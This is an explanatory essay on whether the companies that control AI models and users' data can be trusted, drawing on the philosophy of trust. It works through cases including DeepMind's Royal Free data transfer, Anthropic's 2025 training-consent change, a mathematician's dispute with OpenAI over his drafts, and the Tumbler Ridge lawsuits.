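# Trusting the organisations that control AI systems and data, and a precautionary principle for AI

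## Control over AI systems and data, and what it means to trust an organisation

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also decide who may use these systems, on what terms, and what happens to the text, pictures and records that people feed into them. Hospitals, ministries and ordinary users depend on these decisions but can check few of them. This raises the question of what makes an organisation worthy of trust, and whether the answer lies in what its leaders say they intend or in what they do. Philosophers and management scholars were asking this long before AI chatbots existed. A second question is whether to apply the precautionary principle to AI, as some people would like. The principle comes from environmental law and, in its usual form, is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against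 serious or irreversible harm. The two questions are connected because precaution is one of the few options a society has when it can neither check an organisation nor trust it.

### What a developer controls, and what outsiders see

A hospital that wants an AI model to turn doctors' dictated notes into letters for patients can try the model out, read the contract and question the sales team. But most of what it would like to know is about what happened before the model went on sale.

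The model learned from training data, an enormous collection of text, images and code that the developer chose. The developer bought some of it, copied much of it from the web, filtered it, and perhaps added conversations with its own earlier users. Developers of the leading models usually publish only a summary of their training data. So the hospital cannot tell whether the model learned from other hospitals' records or from medical advice that is twenty years out of date, and a patient cannot tell whether the data includes her own words.

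Training also requires very large clusters of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the cost is the main reason so few organisations can do it. Computing power is also the part of training that regulators have tried to quantify. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). An outsider might estimate that figure from chip purchases and electricity use, but the exact count is in the developer's own logs.

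Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that in effect are the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, which would let the hospital run the model on its own computers without any letter leaving the building. The hospital would still know no more about the training data, though, and the developer could never recall a faulty version. Other developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet. The hospital then has to trust what the developer says about who can reach the weights, how well they are guarded, and whether the model it uses today is the one it tested last spring.

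When a developer hosts an AI model, whatever users type or upload, such as patients' notes, goes to servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer sets the policy on how long to keep the data, which employees may read it and whether to use it in the next round of training. Users may be able to opt out of training, but they cannot see what the developer then does with their data. Concerns about this control over data became concrete in Britain after a London hospital trust passed patients' records to Google's DeepMind in 2015.

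The company also decides when a model is ready for release, who gets it first, which uses to forbid and when to withdraw it. A hospital that has rebuilt its paperwork around one model may have to start again when the company retires it. Outsiders see these decisions but not the reasoning behind them, including whether someone on the safety team objected or a rival's launch date changed the schedule. Kierans and colleagues think competition gives companies a standing reason to put capability ahead of careful testing. They also cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, to speed up their own research, while regulators have no view of them. Outsiders therefore see even less when a company decides not to release a model. A government can demand documents that a hospital cannot, but someone in the government has to know that there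 is something to ask about.

In *Trusting groups* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Bennett gives the example of someone who suspects a local factory of polluting the water. That person can believe the company's public statements, read the evidence it files with the environmental regulator, or test the waste water. Outsiders test released AI models in a similar way, by putting thousands of awkward requests to them and recording the responses. But they can directly test almost nothing that happens before a model's release.

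Companies have respectable reasons for some of this secrecy. If any outsider could inspect a model's weights, a thief could copy them. Opening the conversation logs to auditors would let more strangers read people's medical worries, and a full account of how a model did on a test of bioweapons knowledge would interest people who want to make such weapons. These reasons don't help the hospital, however. According to Kierans and colleagues, safety claims are verified by the companies themselves or by evaluators under contract to test the final product.

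The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework. In it the developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, which usually include help with making biological weapons and skill at breaking into computer systems. The developer also describes the level at which each capability becomes alarming and commits to certain steps when a model reaches that level, such as tighter security around the weights or a delayed release. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and the other two companies followed within a year. A framework gives outsiders a written standard to hold the developer to, but the developer writes the standard, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the document afterwards, as all three have done.

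A voluntary standard may still carry some legal weight. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not simply by common practice in the trade. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a published AI standard could help a court decide what a careful developer would have done, even where no statute applies. However, a person harmed by a model would need to prove what the developer knew and did, and outsiders do not have those records.

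### Reliance and trust

So the hospital relies on the developer's word. In everyday speech that already counts as trust, but many philosophers would want to know more first, because of a distinction Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying. They may count on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they no longer trust, they only rely. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as reliance on another's good will. People who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on him. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but would have had no complaint against him.

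*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that the phrase "let down" has tended to drop out of later discussion, and philosophers often write as though every failure of trust were a betrayal. The milder category of being let down is useful when discussing AI companies. A developer that retires a model at short notice lets its customers down, whereas one that quietly trains on patients' letters after promising never to do so betrays them.

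Baier treats trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and gives B some discretion in looking after it. B can therefore fail A without any ill will, by going beyond what A entrusted to B. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because nobody entrusted her with the decor. A developer that receives clinic notes in order to write letters, and uses them to build a diagnostic tool, is in much the same position even if the tool saves lives, because the hospital did not hand over the notes for that purpose.

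Outsiders see little of what these organisations do, but limited knowledge is part of the idea of trust. Baier wrote in a later article, quoted in *The Moral Weight of Trust* by the ELCA (an American Lutheran church), that trust "cannot be given except by those who have only limited knowledge". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* asks whether somebody who monitors another person closely enough has stopped trusting them. If so, a demand for audits expresses distrust, and a company has some reason to resent it. Baier also warned that trust is a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. She would keep her moral tests for cases where some distrust already exists, though she called that policy a very risky bet on the justice of the system one lives in. The bet is probably worth making between friends, but a hospital would apparently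 lose nothing by replacing its trust in a software supplier with well-informed reliance.

### An honest company changes hands

Suppose two former hospital doctors found a company, Calder, to make the letter-writing model. Calder's published policy is to delete patients' notes after thirty days, never train on them, and release no new version of the model until an outside clinician has tested it. The founders mean this, and for four years they keep to it, at some expense. Then they sell Calder to a far larger firm that makes diagnostic software and would find a steady supply of clinic notes extremely useful. Within a year both founders have left. The staff, the servers, the name and, for the time being, the wording of the policy remain. What does the hospital still have reason to expect from Calder?

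Management scholars would probably start with Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They reviewed earlier work, including one author's list of ten conditions of trust, and reduced the qualities that make someone trustworthy to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is sticking to principles which that person finds acceptable, so being consistently devoted to profit at all costs is not enough. A party can have some of these qualities and lack others, as when a mentor is expert and upright but feels no attachment to the junior colleague who confides in her.

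The sale of Calder affects its ability, benevolence and integrity differently. Ability probably goes up, since the buyer has more engineers. Benevolence towards this particular hospital came mostly from the founders, and it leaves with them. Integrity is harder to judge. Mayer and colleagues would look for consistent past actions, a match between words and deeds, and credible reports from third parties. Calder has four good years of all three, but that record belongs to two people who no longer work there. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before benevolence can be observed, and that benevolence matters more as the parties get to know each other. If that is right, the sale returns the hospital to the start of the relationship, except that its notes are now flowing to Calder and its typists have gone. Mayer and colleagues built their model for two specific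 parties, and they warn that vagueness about who is trusting whom encourages people to shift between levels of analysis. The hospital makes this mistake if it credits Calder as a company with what it learned about the two doctors who founded it.

Russell Hardin's account of trust, which he called encapsulated interest, hardly depends on sincerity. In a passage from his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced on the InterPARES Trust reference site, one person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue and so has their own reasons to take the first person's interests into account. When Calder had nine customers, losing one would have hurt, but the buyer has thousands, and the hospital's notes may be worth more to it than the hospital's subscription. Of all the accounts, the hospital would get the earliest warning from this one. An outsider can find out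 much of what the hospital would need to know, such as how the buyer makes its money, how large a customer the hospital is, and how long it would take to switch.

Some philosophers deny that this is trust. Laurence Becker objected that such "cognitive" trust is indistinguishable from knowledge and power; *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, replies that Becker over-simplifies. Whether or not it counts as trust, Becker's objection describes the hospital's new position fairly well, since its protection now consists of whatever bargaining power it has left. Hardin's account also has a separate gap, because an interest in continuing a relationship ends when one side is about to leave. If the two founders kept deleting notes faithfully in their last month, when the buyer's money was already on its way, they had some other reason.

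The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust should depend on evidence. To place trust intelligently, in her words as REF's *O'Neill 1* quotes them (the REF is Britain's national assessment of university research), people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". The same qualities appear in the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, the record of an event at which she and the head of Citi's British business discussed trust in companies. Because only "the relevant matters" count, the hospital need not make up its mind about Calder as a whole. It can go on trusting the letters to be accurate, because its doctors read them every day, and decline to trust Calder to delete the notes, because nobody at the hospital has ever seen that happen. But suppose the buyer stops deleting in March and rewords the policy in September. For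 six months Calder is dishonest in a relevant matter and the hospital has no means of noticing. This is more than bad luck because, as an essay in the BBC series *A Point of View* explains, untrustworthy people have to pass for trustworthy ones, so they will try to withhold the evidence or bury it in publicity.

Baier proposes that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each side's knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. In Calder's early years, its relationship with the hospital would have passed this test easily. The hospital was counting on the founders' professional pride, which is one of Baier's own examples of a motive that exposure tends to strengthen. After the sale, the buyer may be counting on the hospital's failure to read the revised terms, or on the cost of moving elsewhere. If the hospital's managers found that out, they would start looking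 for another supplier, so the relationship fails Baier's test even if no note has yet gone astray. She does allow that some ignorance is proper, since people can trust intelligence officers without knowing what the officers know. A developer could fairly say the same of its weights or its bioweapons tests, but not of how long it keeps a patient's letter.

The founders were sincere, and while they ran Calder, their sincerity was a good reason to expect good conduct, but it could not bind the buyer. A hospital that wanted protection after the sale needed a commitment that would remain after the founders left. Whether an organisation can have such commitments is disputed.

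### Whether a group can be trusted at all

In her 2017 chapter *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Katherine Hawley asks what people would lose if they stopped describing groups as trustworthy and described them only as reliable. For individuals the loss would be serious, because nobody has a general duty to be reliable. If a headteacher always lets noisy children out at midday, and a neighbour takes this as her signal for lunch, the headteacher wrongs no one by keeping them in. People need the idea of trustworthiness to pick out the cases where someone does owe it to others to be reliable. Hawley thinks they can do without this idea when they talk about groups.

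Hawley's first main argument is that the public can treat a company's statement like a reading from a complicated machine and ask whether the machine tends to give true readings. The spokesperson is not personally vouching for the statement's truth, and possibly nobody else in the company is either. Her second is that people can direct their resentment at individuals. A householder who finds graffiti on her door resents whoever did it without knowing the name, and people can likewise resent those who founded, designed, ran or were supposed to oversee an organisation that misled them. This applies even to a propaganda outfit whose staff all do their jobs properly, since somebody set it up or keeps it going. Finally, she says that people may simply require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in the respects that matter. That qualification matters a great deal for AI, because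 frontier developers are mostly private companies and the public can require things of them only through law or contract. Hawley tentatively concludes that those who want a notion of group trustworthiness must show what it is for. She does not claim to have proved that groups cannot be trustworthy.

Bennett accepts much of what Hawley says about resentment. He agrees that corporate negligence is rarely a personal slight, even in a case like BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed eleven workers. But he thinks trust doesn't require resentment. Someone who disapproves of drug companies that care only about profit might still have relied on them, without trusting them, to produce a Covid vaccine quickly, because the profit motive was dependable. For Bennett, trusting a group means expecting it to act *because of* a commitment, so the group must be able to take on commitments, understand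 them, act on them, and respond when others give it reasons. Companies do these things in ordinary ways whenever they sign a contract or work out what an environmental permit obliges them to do. These abilities don't depend only on the staff. Bennett observes that people can have confidence in an institution "despite a change of personnel", and can doubt an institution full of admirable individuals because its bureaucracy will thwart them.

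Neither philosopher writes about takeovers, but the sale of Calder is a fair test of both their accounts. If deleting notes after thirty days was only a habit of the founders, described on the website, then it was never Calder's commitment in Bennett's sense, and the sale reveals this. But if the hospital's contract required deletion and set a penalty for breach, the software deleted notes automatically, and an employee had the job of checking, then the buyer acquired the commitment along with the servers, and the hospital has some basis for trust. In a doctoral thesis on trust in business, Clark (2024) argues that organisations can be trustworthy by responding to the obligation that arises when one party offers its reliability to another as a reason to act. Calder made such an offer when it bid for the hospital's work, so on Clark's account it took on a further obligation. That obligation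 plausibly stays with the company when the founders leave.

In practice the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A follower of Hawley and a follower of Bennett would both tell the hospital to read the contract and inspect the deletion software, the first to check whether Calder is a reliable mechanism and the second to check whether it has commitments of its own. They would differ if something went wrong, and Hawley's view then has an advantage, because saying "Calder betrayed us" can let particular people escape blame, including two sincere doctors who sold a store of confidential medical information without restricting what the buyer could do with it. Bennett's view is more useful beforehand, because it gives outsiders a reason to ask who or what would keep an AI company's promise if its present leaders left, and if nobody can answer, the promise is only a statement about those leaders.

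### Being trusted and being trustworthy

An organisation's trustworthiness is different from the trust other people place in it, but the two are easily confused. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics. They note that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a real attribute of the thing trusted and for somebody's perception of it. They also found that the concept is contested, and that those with the power to define it tend to shape it. People also confuse trust with trustworthiness in public debate. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the British parliament, O'Neill rejects three common claims about trust: that it has declined, that there should be more of it, and that the task is to rebuild it. The second is the most important to reject here, because if Calder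 had stopped deleting notes, it would be bad for people to trust it more.

Surveys measure trust rather than trustworthiness, and their findings suggest that a company benefits from being trusted whether or not it deserves to be. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative online survey of Americans from 2023. Respondents said how far they trusted the government, AI companies and AI systems, how risky they thought advanced AI was, and whether they would support measures ranging from slowing development to banning some systems. Support for regulation was broad, but it was stronger among people who trusted the government more and weaker among people who trusted AI companies more. The survey cannot show which attitude produces the other, since people who dislike regulation in general may trust the companies for that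 reason. The answers also date from the first year after ChatGPT's launch, and opinion may have changed a lot since. Still, if the association holds, a frontier developer that gains public trust can expect less pressure for outside checks, and it can gain that trust through advertising as well as good conduct.

Trust also varies with the person who gives it. Between February and April 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed people in mainland China who had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product, and kept 405 of 476 questionnaires. Respondents rated DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT on five-point scales. Those with more confidence in their country's institutions felt warmer towards DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably relative to ChatGPT. DeepSeek's advantage was smaller among those with less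 confidence. The sample leaned towards young students and does not represent the Chinese public, and the questions were about the models, not the companies behind them. But because everyone rated the same two products, a good part of the difference in trust came from how respondents felt about their own government rather than from anything the developers did.

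## Organisations that hold people's data

Anyone who gives an organisation data has to trust it for longer than they deal with it. A hospital that stops trusting a software supplier can stop paying it, but cannot take back the records it has already sent, which the supplier may go on reading and copying for years. Hardin's theory of trust depends on the trusted party wanting to keep the relationship going, and that does not protect someone who closed her account five years ago.

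Reusing data also leaves no visible trace. A medical record looks the same after a company has used it to test a new product, whereas a car that a garage has lent to a stranger shows extra mileage. Using data for something other than what people handed it over for is a change of purpose. The new purpose may be a good one, and people might well have agreed to it, but they rarely find out in time to object. The company may also be sold. As in the Calder example, the buyer gets its records, which may be the reason for the purchase.

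Developers cannot easily remove data from an AI model once they have trained it. Each training example shifts billions of weights by tiny amounts and later examples shift them again, so no one set of weights holds a given patient's letter. Deleting the letter from the company's servers does not change the model. The sure way to remove the letter's influence is to train the model again without it, which for a frontier model means repeating months of very expensive computation. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to show that such a method has removed the information and not just stopped the model from outputting it.

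### DeepMind and the Royal Free

In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London, a group of public hospitals, approached DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. They wanted help with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has few symptoms at first and that researchers link to about 40,000 deaths a year in Britain. DeepMind built them a phone app called Streams. It ran blood test results through a formula that the National Health Service (NHS) had already published and alerted a doctor or nurse when a result looked dangerous. The formula involved no machine learning. According to DeepMind's 2017 post *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day.

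The hospital sent far more data than kidney alerts seemed to need. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) examines the eight-page agreement that the hospital signed with Google UK Limited in September 2015. The agreement covered kidney alerts, but also "detection, diagnosis and decision support" for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and it did not rule out AI. That November, the records of about 1.6 million people began to flow to servers that processed data for DeepMind, and nobody asked the patients or told them. The records included five years of blood tests and details of hospital stays for problems such as broken bones.

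DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without saying how much data it held. The public learned the scale two months later from an investigation by Hodson in *New Scientist*. DeepMind and the hospital replied that all of the data served the patients' direct care. This mattered legally because British rules let a hospital assume a patient's consent when it shares her records with someone who is treating her. Powles and Hodson thought the argument was too broad. By the hospital's own figure, about one in six in-patients suffers acute kidney injury, and the data also covered people who had left years before or died. If DeepMind could hold all these records in case a patient's kidneys later failed, it could hold every NHS patient's records for the same reason.

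An alert system needs some patient history, since a doctor wants to know whether a bad result is new. Powles and Hodson suggested that DeepMind fetch past records only for patients who had just had the relevant blood test. That sounds like a sensible compromise, though hospital computers may not have been able to do it.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. Its main complaint, in *Royal Free* (2017), was that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but instead it asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the hospital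 had done all this. By then the ICO also accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data. So the objection to the amount of data has held up less well than the objection that nobody told the patients.

The ruling was against the hospital alone because data protection law treats controllers and processors differently. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal responsibility, while a data processor only follows the controller's instructions. The 2015 agreement called the hospital the controller and DeepMind the processor. Powles and Hodson replied that legal status depends on what an organisation actually does, and that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller because it was using its own expertise to decide how to store, structure and test the data. The ICO treated DeepMind as a processor, as did a lawyer whom DeepMind's own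 review panel had consulted. This left the organisation that best understood the technology with less of the responsibility. Critics complained that the ICO had accepted the agreement's label without testing it.

DeepMind made a formal complaint about the article to the journal, as *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) records. It objected that Powles and Hodson had studied a contract that had since been replaced, and later that the ICO had disagreed with them about who controlled the data. The first objection is weak, since Powles and Hodson had said which period they were covering, and replacing a two-year contract after little more than thirteen months suggests that something was wrong with it. But in a 2017 post, DeepMind admitted that the first agreement should have been much more detailed and that the company had thought too little about patients: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."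 It also published its later NHS contracts, which was more than the law required.

It is less clear whether DeepMind ever meant to use these records for AI. TechCrunch reported that DeepMind applied in 2015 for ethical approval to do so, and that it has always maintained it never used them this way. The campaign group medConfidential (2017) noticed that DeepMind had told the press it would need a further agreement with the hospital before any research, but had told the research regulator that it already had the hospital's full approval, subject to ethics clearance. This is evidence of what DeepMind hoped to do in 2015, but not that anyone trained a model on the records, which patients had no way to check.

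### Which promise did DeepMind break?

From early 2016, DeepMind assured the public that the Royal Free's data "will never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson had no reason to think this assurance insincere, but they found little or no legal basis for it in DeepMind's dealings with the hospital. Like Calder before the sale, DeepMind's health business had made a sincere pledge, but nothing bound a later management to keep it.

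Reviewers chosen by DeepMind saw this most clearly. When the company launched its health business, it invited nine public figures to review the work. They were unpaid, signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense. Powles and Hodson doubted that reviewers picked by the company would ever seriously oppose it, but in June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked more or less the right questions. By then, the pledge on DeepMind's website said that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", and no longer included the word "products". The panel asked whether people could rely on this pledge, given that a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. It also asked whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, could order DeepMind to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could undo. It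 recommended finding ways to make public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. Powles called this "trust demolition" in a comment that Computer Weekly reprinted. The company replied that the hospitals kept control. Dominic King, who led the team, told Digital Health (*Royal Free*, 2018) that no contracts had moved "at this stage" and that none would without the hospitals' consent. He seems to have kept his word. The move took until September 2019, when DeepMind announced that the hospitals had had time to ask questions and decide whether to carry on. King had spoken of four NHS partnerships using Streams, and the 2019 announcement named three, so the hospitals could probably have refused.

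Whether DeepMind broke the pledge depends on which version is used and how it is interpreted. If it meant that nobody would link a patient's blood tests to her Gmail account or use them to target adverts, there is no public evidence that anybody did. But the 2016 version also mentioned Google products, and that version was broken once Google ran Streams, because Streams was then a Google product containing patients' records. The later wording leaves more room for argument. Google did become involved, though most patients who heard either version would probably have understood that it would not.

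The company's reply about control is partly persuasive. A processor may act only on the controller's instructions, so moving engineers from one part of Alphabet to another gave them no new rights over the records. Google had also owned DeepMind all along, and a Google company had signed the first agreement. But DeepMind had made its pledge to the public, and only the person who receives a promise can waive it. A hospital's consent could therefore make the transfer lawful without releasing DeepMind from what it had told the patients. A hospital may also have little practical control over work it doesn't understand. Powles and Hodson found no sign that the Royal Free knew in any detail how DeepMind was processing the data, and before the move the ICO told hospitals to consider measures beyond the contract, such as audits.

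The review panel ended with the move. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for a business with international plans, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The panel's closure is less famous than the pledge, but it is easier to establish as a let-down. That June the panel had published twelve principles, and DeepMind had agreed that the reviewers could judge it by them. They intended to do so every year but did so only once. DeepMind had set up the panel and had the final say on new members, so it could also close the panel when its questions became most relevant.

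Patients got nothing from the courts. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. In England, everyone in such a representative claim must have the same interest in it, so his lawyers could argue only from what all the patients had in common. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that the Court of Appeal ruled against the claim in December 2024 because not every member of the group could show a realistic prospect of proving that they reasonably expected privacy in the records concerned, since some people's records contained very little. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) reports that the court also said claims of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring". By then Google had shut down the Streams app, as it had told hospitals in 2021 it planned to do.

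### New terms for users' chats

Until August 2025, Anthropic, unlike its competitors, did not by default train its Claude models on the conversations of people with personal accounts. That month it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that these users would have to choose whether to allow such training. Anthropic would keep their chats for five years if they agreed and continue to delete them after thirty days if they refused. The company said real conversations would help it build more capable models and better safeguards against misuse.

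Anthropic handled this much better than DeepMind and the Royal Free handled the 2015 transfer. It announced the change beforehand, gave people about a month to decide and let them refuse without losing the service. It also didn't train on old conversations unless the user reopened them. It would be unreasonable to call that a betrayal. But the window that asked for the decision had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which Anthropic had already set to "on". A relationship passes Baier's test if it would survive each side's knowing what the other was relying on. Anthropic's relationship with its users passes if it was relying on them to agree because they thought training was worthwhile, but not if it was relying on them to click the big button. An outsider could get some idea of which it was by comparing how many people agreed with how many would have turned the switch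 on if it had been off by default.

Users who refuse can change their minds at any time, but those who agree can only stop future training, because Anthropic cannot remove their chats from a model it has already trained. The new terms applied to people who had only the published policy to rely on, and not to businesses, government agencies or developers who pay to build on Claude. These customers have contracts, and often lawyers to read them.

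### Buckmaster's drafts

Privacy rules are mostly about personal details, but people also give AI companies their ideas. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year. They had used both companies' tools, and Buckmaster says all their drafts went into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August and later learned that OpenAI had a team using a similar approach. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to their sessions or had been trained on them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again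 about training and, by his account, got no answer.

Their work could have reached OpenAI's model in several ways. An employee or an AI agent could have opened the drafts, though OpenAI denies this. The model could also have learned from the drafts in training, and OpenAI's position on this has shifted. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company at first could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), OpenAI has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Finally, OpenAI could have learned of the work through gossip, and it says it launched its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the famous prize problems had been solved.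 Its agents finished about 88 hours later. Knowing that somebody has solved a problem is an advantage, but learning this from a rumour is not a misuse of anyone's data.

If the denial is accurate, it covers the breakthrough of 15 August, which is probably the part that matters most, but it does not obviously cover the roughly ten months of drafts before that. The data was de-identified, but that does not help much. Removing the name from a medical record protects the patient, whereas a mathematician's draft is valuable for its mathematics, which remains after the name is removed.

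No public evidence shows that the drafts trained the model. Buckmaster cannot produce any because whatever exists is at OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot clear itself by repeating its denial. An independent examiner could largely settle the matter with some of OpenAI's records. The settings on the Codex accounts would show whether the users had allowed training, and a dated list of training files would show whether the sessions were included. Logs of what the agents opened during those 88 hours would test the claim that nobody looked anything up. If OpenAI still has a version of the model from before the project began, it could give that version the same problem. Success would show that the model hadn't needed the drafts, but failure would prove little because earlier versions are usually weaker.

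Comparing the two proofs is of limited use because mathematicians who attack the same problem with the same known tools often arrive at similar arguments. An odd piece of notation or an uncorrected slip from an unpublished draft would be much stronger evidence. Someone could also give the model the first half of a draft and see if it continues in the authors' words, but a model can learn an idea from a page without being able to reproduce the text.

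### Tumbler Ridge

The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of doing too little with a user's data, whereas the complaint in the earlier cases was that a company did too much. On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother, and then five children and a staff member at her old school, before killing herself. OpenAI had not told the police about her ChatGPT conversations on gun violence, although its safety team had flagged them in June 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) recounts from the *Guardian*'s reporting.

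Survivors sued OpenAI in early September, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province sued later that month, alleging that members of the safety team recommended going to the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. That claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has tested it. OpenAI says its reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for calling the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

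On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, which held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that its position is different from a therapist's, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It has a point, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat, while a chatbot company has only a transcript. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the duty ought to follow from what the company knew. OpenAI had chosen to monitor conversations, and its staff had read these ones and been alarmed. But a company could then avoid the duty by not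 monitoring conversations at all. To prevent that, a court or legislature would have to require monitoring, which would put every user under surveillance.

*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the dispute as one between reporting threats and keeping users' confidences. The conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and that reviewers catch 90 of these but wrongly report one in every 10,000 of the rest. The police would then receive about 10,000 innocent people's names along with the 90 real ones, and some of those innocent people would have confided violent thoughts because the thoughts frightened them. This is a good argument for a high reporting threshold, but a much weaker one for overruling trained staff who have read a particular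 set of conversations and want to call the police, if that is what happened.

OpenAI also holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI then asked a judge to keep the conversations under seal, and the judge allowed only narrow redactions. In its motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals are also selective, because they leave out what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse. People outside the case can learn that only from the conversations themselves.

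### Purpose limits and deleted models

The main legal protection against a change of purpose is a rule called purpose limitation. The British act that the Royal Free broke required organisations to process data "for limited purposes". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which also shaped current British law, has a fuller version, under which an organisation must say what it is collecting data for and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. What people would reasonably expect is an important part of deciding whether a new use is compatible. The rule gives little protection when the stated purpose is broad. The Royal Free's agreement allowed work on almost any illness, and a phrase like "to improve our services" can cover nearly anything a technology company does.

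The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against companies that deceive their customers, including by breaking their own privacy promises. American companies are therefore fairly free to choose what to promise. In a few cases the FTC has made companies that broke the rules delete models as well as data. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, which had said it would delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts on its photo storage app, but kept them. The company had also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete the pictures it should not have kept and any models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from children's data that it had collected through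 a dieting app without their parents' permission.

A deletion order takes away what the company gained, so it deters misuse better than a fine that a large company can treat as a running cost. It also avoids the difficulty of removing one person's data from a model, because the whole model is deleted. But those models were small and cheap compared with a frontier model, which may have learned from the data of millions of people. Hospitals and businesses may also depend on a frontier model by the time anyone complains, so a regulator would hesitate to destroy it over a few thousand misused chats. Some people would therefore add precautionary duties that apply before a company collects data or trains on it. To order deletion, a regulator would also have to show which model had learned from which data, so it would need the developer's own training records, just as Buckmaster does.

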